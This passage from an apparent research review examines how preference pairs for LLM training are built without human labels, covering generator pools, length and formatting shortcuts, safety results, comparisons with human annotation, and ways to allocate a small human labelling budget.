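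Curci and colleagues prove that the shortcut disappears if the labels depend only on real quality and the habit is unrelated to quality across the pool of models. The second condition will often fail. If stronger models generally write longer answers, length will predict the label however many models are in the pool. The generators must also vary within each subject, since the model being trained can learn a separate shortcut for each subject.

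They tested two pools without a judge. One mixed seven of the eight models from the earlier pairs and kept the size rule. The other used nine models, divided into three tiers by their scores on IFEval, GSM8K and the coding test MBPP. Size was no longer a reliable guide across so many families, so the chosen answer always came from the model in the higher tier. The table shows the average change over seven benchmarks.

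| Trained model | Judged data | Average single pair | Best single pair | Seven-model pool | Nine-model pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.32 | +0.79 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.64 | +1.21 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.98 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.80 | +0.49 | +0.06 |

The nine-model pool beat the average single pair for three of the four models, but it never matched the judged data. It beat the best single pair for only two models, though a developer would not know in advance which pair was best. Much of the improvement came from IFEval, one of the three benchmarks used to set the tiers. On the other six benchmarks, the pool beat the average single pair for only two models. For Mistral 7B, the best single pair did slightly better than the judged data.

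The pool's design may have limited its benefit. The three strongest models wrote only chosen answers and the three weakest wrote only rejected ones, while the middle three wrote both. Every pair therefore included at least one answer from a model that always had the same role. A model trained on these pairs could have learned to order all of them by recognising which model wrote each answer, without judging quality. In a judged dataset, by contrast, the same model's answers can be chosen for one prompt and rejected for another.

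*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* also reports problems with combining data from several generator pairs. Training a model on a mixture of the pairs gave a worse result than training on the best pair alone, and training on them one after another left the model worse than it was before training. A method called Preference Delta Aggregation worked better. It trains a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, on each generator pair and then merges the adapters. Simple averaging can cancel useful changes that two adapters store in different forms, so the method rotates the adapters into a common form before merging them.

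With three generator pairs, merging raised Qwen3-8B's average on reasoning tasks by 6.8 points, 2.1 more than the best single pair. On tasks that involve searching for information, the gain with four pairs was 7.3 points, 4.3 more than with the best single pair. The team attributes this to the pairs' complementary skills. Merging should also dilute habits that only one pair teaches, which would fit Curci and colleagues' explanation.

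### Mixed generators and safety

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model on pairs from several models can make it easier to attack. The study used SFT to train six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on general and safety data, then trained each with DPO on several sets of answers to the same 10,000 safety-related prompts. In some sets, a reward model ranked the answers. In others, each answer's source determined its label, as in the size rule.

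They then tested each model on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. Their main measure is the share of answers that GPT-4o gave the worst harmfulness score. A simpler measure counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of the usual refusal phrases. The table averages both measures over the six models, and lower is better.

| Chosen and rejected answers | Attacks that succeed, GPT-4o (%) | Attacks that succeed, phrases (%) |
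|---|---|---|
| Dataset's human-chosen answer over the model's own | 56.5 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | 53.8 | 77.3 |
| A larger model's answer over the model's own | 54.8 | 85.0 |
| Best over worst from six similar models, by reward model | 28.3 | 63.2 |
| Best over worst from eleven models, by reward model | 22.2 | 36.3 |
| Original pairs with human labels | 25.7 | 73.7 |
| Best over worst of the model's own answers, by reward model | 14.3 | 54.2 |

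Labels based solely on the source of the answer gave by far the worst results. But when the team repeated the experiment with general prompts, every kind of data produced about the same average score on five ordinary benchmarks, so a developer who ran only such benchmarks would have missed the problem.

The pattern resembles the one Curci and colleagues describe. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, the training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could separate the chosen and rejected answers nearly perfectly. When the model itself wrote both the chosen and rejected answers, the loss fell gradually and the classifier's scores for the two sets overlapped. Safety was best when the answers were moderately hard to separate. When they were very hard to separate, the pairs probably differed too little to learn from.

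Wang, Chen and colleagues also removed some suspected shortcuts, which Curci and colleagues considered impractical. Working with the human-chosen answers, they separately matched the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers, stripped out formatting marks, and kept only pairs in which both answers were equally relevant to the prompt. The attack success rate was 51% before these changes, 49% after matching lengths, 60% after removing formatting and 53% after filtering for relevance. With only 100 test requests, none of these differences is clearly more than chance. This suggests that length, formatting and relevance were not individually the main cause. The model may have relied on subtler differences, or switched to another shortcut whenever the team removed one.

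The study limits the case for pooling, but less than its title suggests. Both pools did far better than pairing a strong model's answers with the trained model's own, and the larger pool did better than the smaller one. But a reward model ranked the answers in both pools, while the labels in the direct pairings depended only on which model wrote each answer. The improvement may therefore come more from the ranking than from the variety of generators. The paper describes a version in which a reward model also ranked GPT-4o's answers against the trained model's own, which would have helped separate the two explanations, but that version is missing from the full table of safety results.

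The model's own answers were safest on the main measure. The eleven-model pool did better on the phrase-based measure, perhaps because some of its models refuse in standard wording that the test detects. Neither result supports using a pool for safety training without a judge or reward model. The set-up that did best overall also can't get its labels from how the pairs are built, because two samples from the same model and prompt need something to rank them.

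### Traits that pass to the trained model

A generator's traits can also reach the trained model, but only if the two generators differ in them. If both use bold text in 90% of their answers, the difference in rates, p_c − p_r, is zero, and the model learns nothing about bold text from the pairs. SFT on the chosen answers would have taught it to use bold text as often as the generator does. The model trained on pairs learns whatever the stronger generator does more often than the weaker one, whether or not that is an improvement.

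Geng and colleagues' safety tests are partly consistent with this. Tülu-3-8B-SFT seemed to pick up Qwen 2.5 3B's weakness to jailbreaks, but its refusal rate on openly harmful requests stayed at about 96%. Qwen 2.5 3B refuses such requests more often than Qwen 2.5 1.5B does (87.4% compared with 82.1%). When the pairs came from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.5B, the larger generator resisted jailbreaks better, and the trained model lost only 0.9 points of resistance. But the Llama pairs don't fit the pattern, and three generator pairs are too few to establish a rule.

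A developer should therefore compare the two generators on every trait that matters, not just overall quality. For example, if the larger model is worse at admitting ignorance, the size rule will favour the wrong behaviour across the whole dataset.

### Reducing the shortcuts

The most common remedy is a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the answer in tokens:

loss = −log σ( β × ( log-ratio of chosen / length of chosen − log-ratio of rejected / length of rejected ) )

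In ordinary DPO, the log-ratio sums small changes over every token, so a long answer can gain more than a short one. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01. A chosen answer of 700 tokens then has a log-ratio of 7 and a rejected answer of 200 tokens has a log-ratio of 2, even though every token changed by the same amount. Dividing each log-ratio by the answer's length gives 0.01 for both, so the difference is zero.

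Geng et al. and Curci et al. both used this loss and cite the Tülu 3 report for its benefits, but neither compares it with ordinary DPO on fixed pairs. The loss is not enough, since the models in Curci et al.'s experiments still did poorly. It removes the arithmetical advantage of long answers, but the model can still learn the wording and layout that make an answer long.

Another option is to filter the pairs until the habit no longer predicts the label, as the Olmo 3 team did with its limit on length differences. This can discard most of the data. In the example with boxed results, the habit favours the chosen answer in 72% of pairs, the rejected answer in 2% and neither in 26%. A balanced dataset could keep all the ties and the 2% that favour the rejected answer, but only a matching 2% of those that favour the chosen one. That leaves 30% of the pairs, and balancing a second habit would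 remove more. *More is Less* also shows that removing one visible difference may not help.

Filtering by quality leaves the shortcut in place but makes real quality a better predictor of the label. If a developer can check final answers and keeps only the pairs in which the chosen answer is right and the rejected one is wrong, correctness predicts the label perfectly, so the model should rely less on shortcuts such as boxes. For reasoning tasks, Lee and colleagues found that training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest judged gap in quality worked about as well as training on all 16,500. However, they did not measure shortcuts, and a judge that favors long answers would keep the pairs that teach the model to prefer longer ones.

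Developers can also avoid some of the differences when writing the answers. Matched prompts and small revisions keep the two answers close in style, though GPT-4 Turbo's revisions still added some padding. For traits that a program can check, an imitation term in the loss can help. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* found that DPO lowered the share of correctly formatted search steps from 97% to 83%. Switching to ORPO, which combines preference training with SFT on the chosen answers, brought the share back to 97%. Badly formatted answers had already been removed from the chosen side, so in this case the model imitated a desirable habit.

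## How constructed pairs compare with human labels

In most tests of constructed pairs, a language model judges which trained model is better, so a good result may show only that the answers score well with a judge such as GPT-4. A few tests use people's choices as the standard. In the simplest of these, researchers train a reward model on constructed pairs and run it on pairs that people have already labelled. They then count how often it gives the higher score to the answer the person picked.

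### Agreement with people's choices

Yang and colleagues tested RLCD this way on 2,000 labelled pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Every reward model in the table is a tuned LLaMA-7B. The headings give the size of the generator, which for RLAIF was also the judge.

| Source of the training labels | Harmlessness, 7B (%) | Harmlessness, 30B (%) | Helpfulness, 7B (%) | Helpfulness, 30B (%) |
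|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompts (RLCD) | 52.4 | 55.9 | 64.4 | 66.7 |
| Judge (RLAIF) | 35.6 | 45.7 | 60.6 | 66.2 |
| Judge with worked examples | 40.6 | 57.0 | – | – |

Random guessing would score 50%. With 2,000 pairs, a score can vary by chance by about two points either way, so 52.4% on harmlessness is hardly better than guessing. The helpfulness scores are clearly better than chance, but with the 30B generator, the judge's labels did just as well as the constructed ones.

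RLAIF's 35.6% agreement with human labels is below chance, and much further from it than RLCD's 52.4%. Reversing all of the RLAIF reward model's verdicts would have raised agreement to 64.4%, so the judge's labels did carry information about harmlessness, but they tended to favor the more harmful answer. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model asked which answer is "less harmful" may react to the word "harmful" and pick the worse one. The judging prompts also asked for some helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.

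Agreement with human labels poorly predicted how the trained models behaved. RLAIF with the 30B judge produced a model that avoided harmful answers reasonably well, even though its reward model disagreed with the human labels more often than not. Yang and colleagues suspect some of these labels are wrong or biased. The labels come from the same Anthropic project as those described by Bai and colleagues, who report that workers had rewarded evasive answers. A reward model that scored a thoughtful reply above a stock refusal could therefore agree less often with such labels.

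Even a perfect reward model would not reach 100%, because people make mistakes and disagree. Suppose that every pair has a truly better answer and that each labeller finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two labellers then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

InstructGPT's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, which gives q = 0.836. A perfect reward model would match a single label 83.6% of the time, more often than two contractors match each other. A reward model that is right with probability p would match it with probability

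p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Solving for p gives RLCD an accuracy of about 75% on helpfulness, rather than 66.7%, and 59% on harmlessness, rather than 55.9%. These estimates are rough because the 72.6% agreement rate comes from a different company's workers. If Anthropic's workers agreed less often, the true accuracies would be higher. Still, label noise can't explain the harmlessness result unless the workers were close to guessing.

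Training on the constructed pairs from Kim and colleagues' ALMoST gave 65.2% accuracy, the same as training on Anthropic's single-turn human comparisons. Training on the full set of 43,835 human comparisons raised accuracy to 71.8%. Kim and colleagues describe their result as 90% of this upper bound, but that figure includes the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. The constructed pairs gave about 70% of the full human set's improvement over guessing.

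The comparison favours the human labels in one respect, because the human training labels came from the same project as the test labels. The full human set also includes longer conversations, which the constructed pairs lack. But the constructed pairs also relied on human judgments, since their second filter was based on StackExchange votes.

Kim and colleagues ran a smaller test of their reward model on 221 comparisons published by Askell and colleagues. It chose the right answer in 74.6% of the helpfulness items and 67.2% of the harmlessness items. The groups are too small for the difference to mean much by itself, but RLCD's results are also higher for helpfulness than for harmlessness. One possible reason is that a better model or prompt usually makes an answer more useful, while a harmless answer sometimes has to be less useful.

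### Training on one kind of label or the other

Agreement tests measure the reward model, but developers care more about the final model. Three experiments described earlier include a model trained on constructed labels and one trained on human labels.

| Experiment | The same for both | Different apart from the label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLMA against DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF's labels | Test questions and GPT-4 as evaluator | Answers and loss | Constructed pairs won 45% of comparisons and lost 34% |
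| *More is Less*, GPT-4o's answers over the model's own | Starting models, prompts and DPO | Answers | Attacks succeeded 53.8% of the time with constructed labels and 25.7% with human ones |
| *Self-Taught Evaluators* against HelpSteer2 | Training procedure and benchmark | Instructions and answers | The judge scored 88.3% with constructed pairs and 87.0% with human annotations |

The first and third results slightly favour constructed labels. The second strongly favours human labels, but it is nearly a tie by the study's simpler measure, which looks for refusal phrases.

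The benchmark behind the third result, RewardBench, has known faults. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that in its mathematics pairs, the chosen answers put the result in a box while the rejected ones use a different format. GPT-4 also decided which answer was correct for some of the tricky chat questions, the category where the constructed pairs had raised the score most. Part of that gain may therefore reflect agreement with GPT-4, and agreement with people on MT-Bench rose by only about a point.

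None of these experiments isolates the effect of the label, because the answers changed as well. A clean test would train two models on the same constructed pairs, one with human labels and the other with the rule's labels. Geng and colleagues ran this test with GPT-4o labels in place of human ones and found little difference. No recent study seems to have run it with human labels, though one may have gone unnoticed.

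### Human labels against a judge's

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide further evidence on how human labels compare with a judge's. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, they trained Tülu 2 13B, a model based on Llama 2, with DPO on each of 14 public datasets. The experiment doesn't test labels assigned by construction, but it helps show how useful human labels are. The table shows some of the results, and its last column is the average across six groups of benchmarks.

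| Dataset | Who labelled it | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| AlpacaFarm | People | 9,686 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| AlpacaFarm | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| HelpSteer | People, scoring several qualities | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | People | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
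| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Visitors to the site | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, scoring several qualities | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

UltraFeedback did best, and its size does not explain why. Ivison and colleagues cut Anthropic's data to the same 60,908 pairs, and the model trained on it with DPO averaged 57.8, 3.2 points behind the one trained on UltraFeedback. With PPO, the gap was 4.3 points. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the labels may account for only part of the gap.

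AlpacaFarm, a research framework for simulating human feedback, allows a closer comparison because one project collected both the human and the GPT-4 labels. Training on the GPT-4 labels gave an average score 0.7 points higher, but that set had twice as many pairs. Neither set changed the model's starting average by a full point, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether human or GPT-4 labels are better.

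The choice of tests probably favoured GPT-4's labels. GPT-4 is the judge in AlpacaEval, which counts towards the instruction-following score, and GPT-derived models grade the truthfulness answers. Training on UltraFeedback helped most in those two areas. Factual knowledge hardly changed with any dataset, whoever had labelled it.

Among the human datasets, how people labelled the pairs mattered at least as much as how many they labelled. Training on HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs worked as well as training on Anthropic's 158,530. HelpSteer's workers scored qualities such as helpfulness separately, and Ivison and colleagues think this explains the result. Their test on UltraFeedback supports that explanation only weakly, since averaging the separate scores gave 61.0 and using GPT-4's single overall score gave 60.3.

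Human labelling has also changed since Anthropic collected the comparisons that served as the standard for RLCD and ALMoST. Wang, Zeng and colleagues consider that dataset low quality because weak models wrote the answers and the project had few checks on its workers. Their own dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, released in March 2025, has 40,476 samples from more than 6,400 annotators. Annotators needed a relevant degree to label science questions and software engineering experience to label code. Three to five people rated each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and wrote a sentence or two to justify the choice.

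The annotators' agreement is high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, but that figure describes the finished dataset, after filtering. For each pair, Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept the three ratings closest to one another. If five people gave −2, −1, −1, +1 and +3, the team would keep the first three ratings, drop the two from people who preferred the second answer, and label the pair −1. They also dropped every pair whose three closest ratings differed by more than two points.

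Reward models trained on this data reached 82.4% on RM-Bench, a newer benchmark on which the best earlier model had scored 70.1%. Wang, Zeng and colleagues did not compare their labels with constructed ones. They say they know of no evidence on how language models compare with specialist annotators, and note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data.

Other pipelines still use a judge to label the answers. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese family of open models, describes sampling four answers per prompt from the model being trained, scoring them with a judge and pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. The team dropped any pair in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. The same pipeline could use human scores, but someone would have to read four answers to every prompt.

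### What people still supply

Methods that need no new human labels still use human work. The table separates what people prepared for each method from what the method reuses from earlier projects.

| Method | Prepared for the method | Taken over from earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| RLCD | 16 pairs of phrases for harmlessness, one for helpfulness and three for story outlines | More than 40,000 conversations for each of harmlessness and helpfulness, from Anthropic's training data |
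| ALMoST | Ten seed questions and eight sample conversations | Votes behind 20,000 StackExchange pairs |
| GPT-4 over InstructGPT | – | The answers and rankings that contractors wrote for InstructGPT |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | – | Tülu 3's prompts, and the feedback used to tune both generators |
| *Open Character Training* | Eleven constitutions of about ten statements each | The tuning of GLM 4.5 Air, which wrote the chosen answers |
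| Nine-model pool | – | Three benchmarks that sorted the generators into tiers |
| West-of-N | – | Existing comparisons, which people supplied for two of the three datasets |

Kim and colleagues count only 18 human annotations for ALMoST, but this leaves out the StackExchange votes used to build the filter that selected its constructed pairs. Yang and colleagues think a model could have generated RLCD's conversations from a much smaller set of examples, but they didn't test this.

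The source of the human input has also changed. RLCD and ALMoST used the original LLaMA models, which had not been tuned on human preferences, so their labels came from hand-written prompts and a general belief that larger models are better. Later recipes need less hand-written text, but they generate responses with models already tuned as assistants. Wang, Zeng and colleagues list Llama and Qwen among the models whose developers relied on human feedback. When Qwen 2.5 3B writes a better answer than Qwen 2.5 1.5B, some of the difference may come from choices people made when Alibaba tuned the two models. Comparing such pairs with new human labels therefore partly means comparing older human judgements with newer ones.

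Developers still save money by using a public model, because they pay nothing for the human judgements already built into it. But those judgements limit what the results can show about training without people. The generators' developers have also already decided what counts as a good answer, often without publishing the instructions they gave their labellers.

### What each kind of label misses

Careful human labelling requires a lot of reading. An average HelpSteer3-Preference sample has about 2,600 characters of conversation and two answers of about 1,700 characters each, or roughly 1,000 words of English. With three to five annotators per sample, the finished dataset required between 120 and 200 million words of reading, not counting discarded samples. Geng and colleagues labelled more than six times as many pairs without anyone reading them. They could also quickly rebuild the whole set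 after changing a generator, whereas a new round of human labelling requires new instructions and training for the annotators.

Contrasting prompts also let a developer choose a single trait. When people judge which answer is better overall, they weigh many traits at once, and the combination can be undesirable. Training on the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes raised Tülu 2's instruction-following score from 44.2 to 50.7 but lowered its safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues take this as a sign that the site's visitors tend to prefer more toxic answers. To improve instruction following without the loss in safety, a developer would have had to filter the votes or ask voters a different question.

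A constructed label can only reflect a difference that someone has managed to put into a prompt or a ranking of models. For story outlines, for example, the RLCD prompt asks for twists and turns, which is only one writer's idea of what makes a story interesting. GPT-4 and human readers often disagreed about the outlines from the two best models, so an automatic check would not have reliably shown whether the prompt had worked. Wang, Zeng and colleagues write that human feedback remains important for qualities such as creativity, pace and plot, because no program can verify them.

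People can also report a fault that nobody had thought of. HelpSteer3-Preference let annotators mark both answers as invalid, and the team removed every sample that received such a mark. A rule would label one of two useless answers as chosen. A developer who reads a few hundred of the annotators' written reasons may also find a problem that no instruction mentioned. But a labeller who sees one pair at a time may not notice that thousands of chosen answers begin with "Sorry".

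Disagreement between people is informative too. If five annotators split three to two over the tone of an answer, a developer could let users choose the tone instead of training the model towards one side. A constructed label doesn't show whether readers would have disagreed. But many projects discard the disagreement in human labels. For example, Wang, Zeng and colleagues released the pairs whose labels averaged out to a tie but did not train their reward models on them.

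Supporters of constructed labels can reply that human labels are also noisy and biased. The three workers who compared ALMoST with other assistants had a kappa of 0.41, usually described as moderate agreement. Ratings may also depend on which company manages the annotators. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI supplied the annotators for science, code and general questions, and their ratings cluster around −2 and +2. Another company, Translated, supplied the annotators for other languages, and their ratings cluster around zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues think the companies may have trained people to express preferences more or less strongly, although the multilingual questions may have been easier for every model.

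A rule that is right 80% of the time is about as accurate as a single human labeler, and it is much cheaper. But adding labelers with different backgrounds can average out some individual biases, and a project can rewrite its instructions when the labels look wrong. The size rule repeats the same mistake wherever the larger model has a recurring flaw, and nothing in the data reveals it. Human labels therefore seem most useful as a check on constructed ones, even when a developer can't afford to replace the whole set with them.

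### Spending a small human budget

The cheapest check is to have people label a random sample of the constructed pairs. If a worker agrees with the rule used to construct them on 70% of 400 pairs, and finds the better answer 83.6% of the time, as in the estimate for InstructGPT, then the rule is right on about 80% of pairs, give or take seven points. A separate sample for each subject would be more useful than one overall sample, because a rule can work well for mathematics and fail for safety.

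The same sample can correct the training itself. A standard statistical method uses the cheap labels on every pair and then adjusts for their average error:

corrected loss = average loss on all pairs, with the rule's labels + average of (loss with the human label − loss with the rule's label) on the sample

The same correction works for a simple count in place of a loss. Suppose the rule picks the longer answer in 78% of 10,000 pairs. In a random sample of 500 of those pairs, the rule picks it 80% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time. The rule's rate is 20 points too high in the sample, so subtracting 20 points from 78% gives a corrected estimate of 58% for the whole set. The human labels remove the rule's bias, and using all 10,000 pairs makes the estimate steadier.

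*DeDPO* (2026) tests a debiased form of DPO on image generators. The experiment combined 1,200 high-quality labelled pairs with a growing number of pairs labelled by Qwen-VLM, a model that reads images. Ordinary DPO improved only slightly and unevenly as pairs were added, and the debiased version outperformed it at every size. Because the synthetic labels came from judges, the result may not apply to labels assigned by construction, but the correction above does not depend on the source of the synthetic labels.

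Another option is to keep the rule's label on easy pairs and send the doubtful ones to people. One way to find the doubtful pairs is to see where the rule and a judge disagree. If the rule is right on 80% of pairs and the judge on 75%, and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 60% of pairs and both are wrong on 5%. They agree on 65% of pairs, and the label is right on 92% of those. People would then need to read only the remaining 35%.

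That is still a lot of reading, since GPT-4o disagreed with the size rule on 19.5% of Geng and colleagues' pairs, or about 51,600, more than all of HelpSteer3-Preference. Correcting those labels might also have changed little if many of the pairs were close in quality. The method also misses any error that the rule and the judge share, such as a preference for long answers. It works best where the rule is weak and people are confident, as when the larger model gives polished but dangerous advice.

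A developer can also plan which pairs to label before any labels exist. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, start from the fact that generating answers costs far less than having people compare them. They suggest writing a large pool of answers and paying only for the most informative comparisons. For DPO with n labelled pairs, they prove that the trained model's shortfall from the best possible one is, with high probability, at most

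(C / n) × trace( I × Σ⁻¹ )

where C is a constant. The matrix Σ describes how much the selected pairs reveal about each direction in which the model's parameters could change, and I describes how much each direction affects the model's behaviour. A matching lower bound shows that, apart from the constant, no method can do better with the same selection of pairs.

Suppose there are only two directions, the first matters four times as much as the second, and each pair gives information about one of them. If a share w of the labels goes to the first direction, the trace is

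4 / w + 1 / (1 − w)

An even split of labels gives a trace of 8 + 2 = 10. Giving two thirds of the labels to the first direction lowers the trace to 6 + 3 = 9, the minimum, so the developer needs 10% fewer labels for the same guarantee. Giving the first direction 95% would raise the trace to about 24, because the second direction would get only 5%. The ideal selection depends on the best model's parameters, which nobody knows in advance, so Han and colleagues use the starting model's instead.

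The experiment used GPT-2 Large, an old and small model, with film reviews and only 175 labels. One version selected 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with two answers. The other generated eight answers to each of 175 prompts and selected one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt. Both methods did better than arbitrary selection, but a sentiment classifier, rather than human judges, scored the results.

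A larger test used Anthropic's human-labelled pairs and a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Han and colleagues' selection again beat an arbitrary one, with GPT-4.1 as the evaluator. But the two budgets they report in detail were 50% and 60% of the 160,800 available pairs, so the test gives little evidence about how the method would work for a developer who can afford only a few hundred labels.

Pairs chosen for being informative or difficult are not a random sample, so they can't be used directly to estimate how often a rule is right. If the developer knows each pair's chance of selection, they can correct for this by weighting each pair by the inverse of that chance. A pair with a 10% chance then counts ten times, and one with a 50% chance counts twice. Weighting can't account for pairs that had no chance of selection, which is a reason to set aside part of even a small budget for pairs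 drawn at random.
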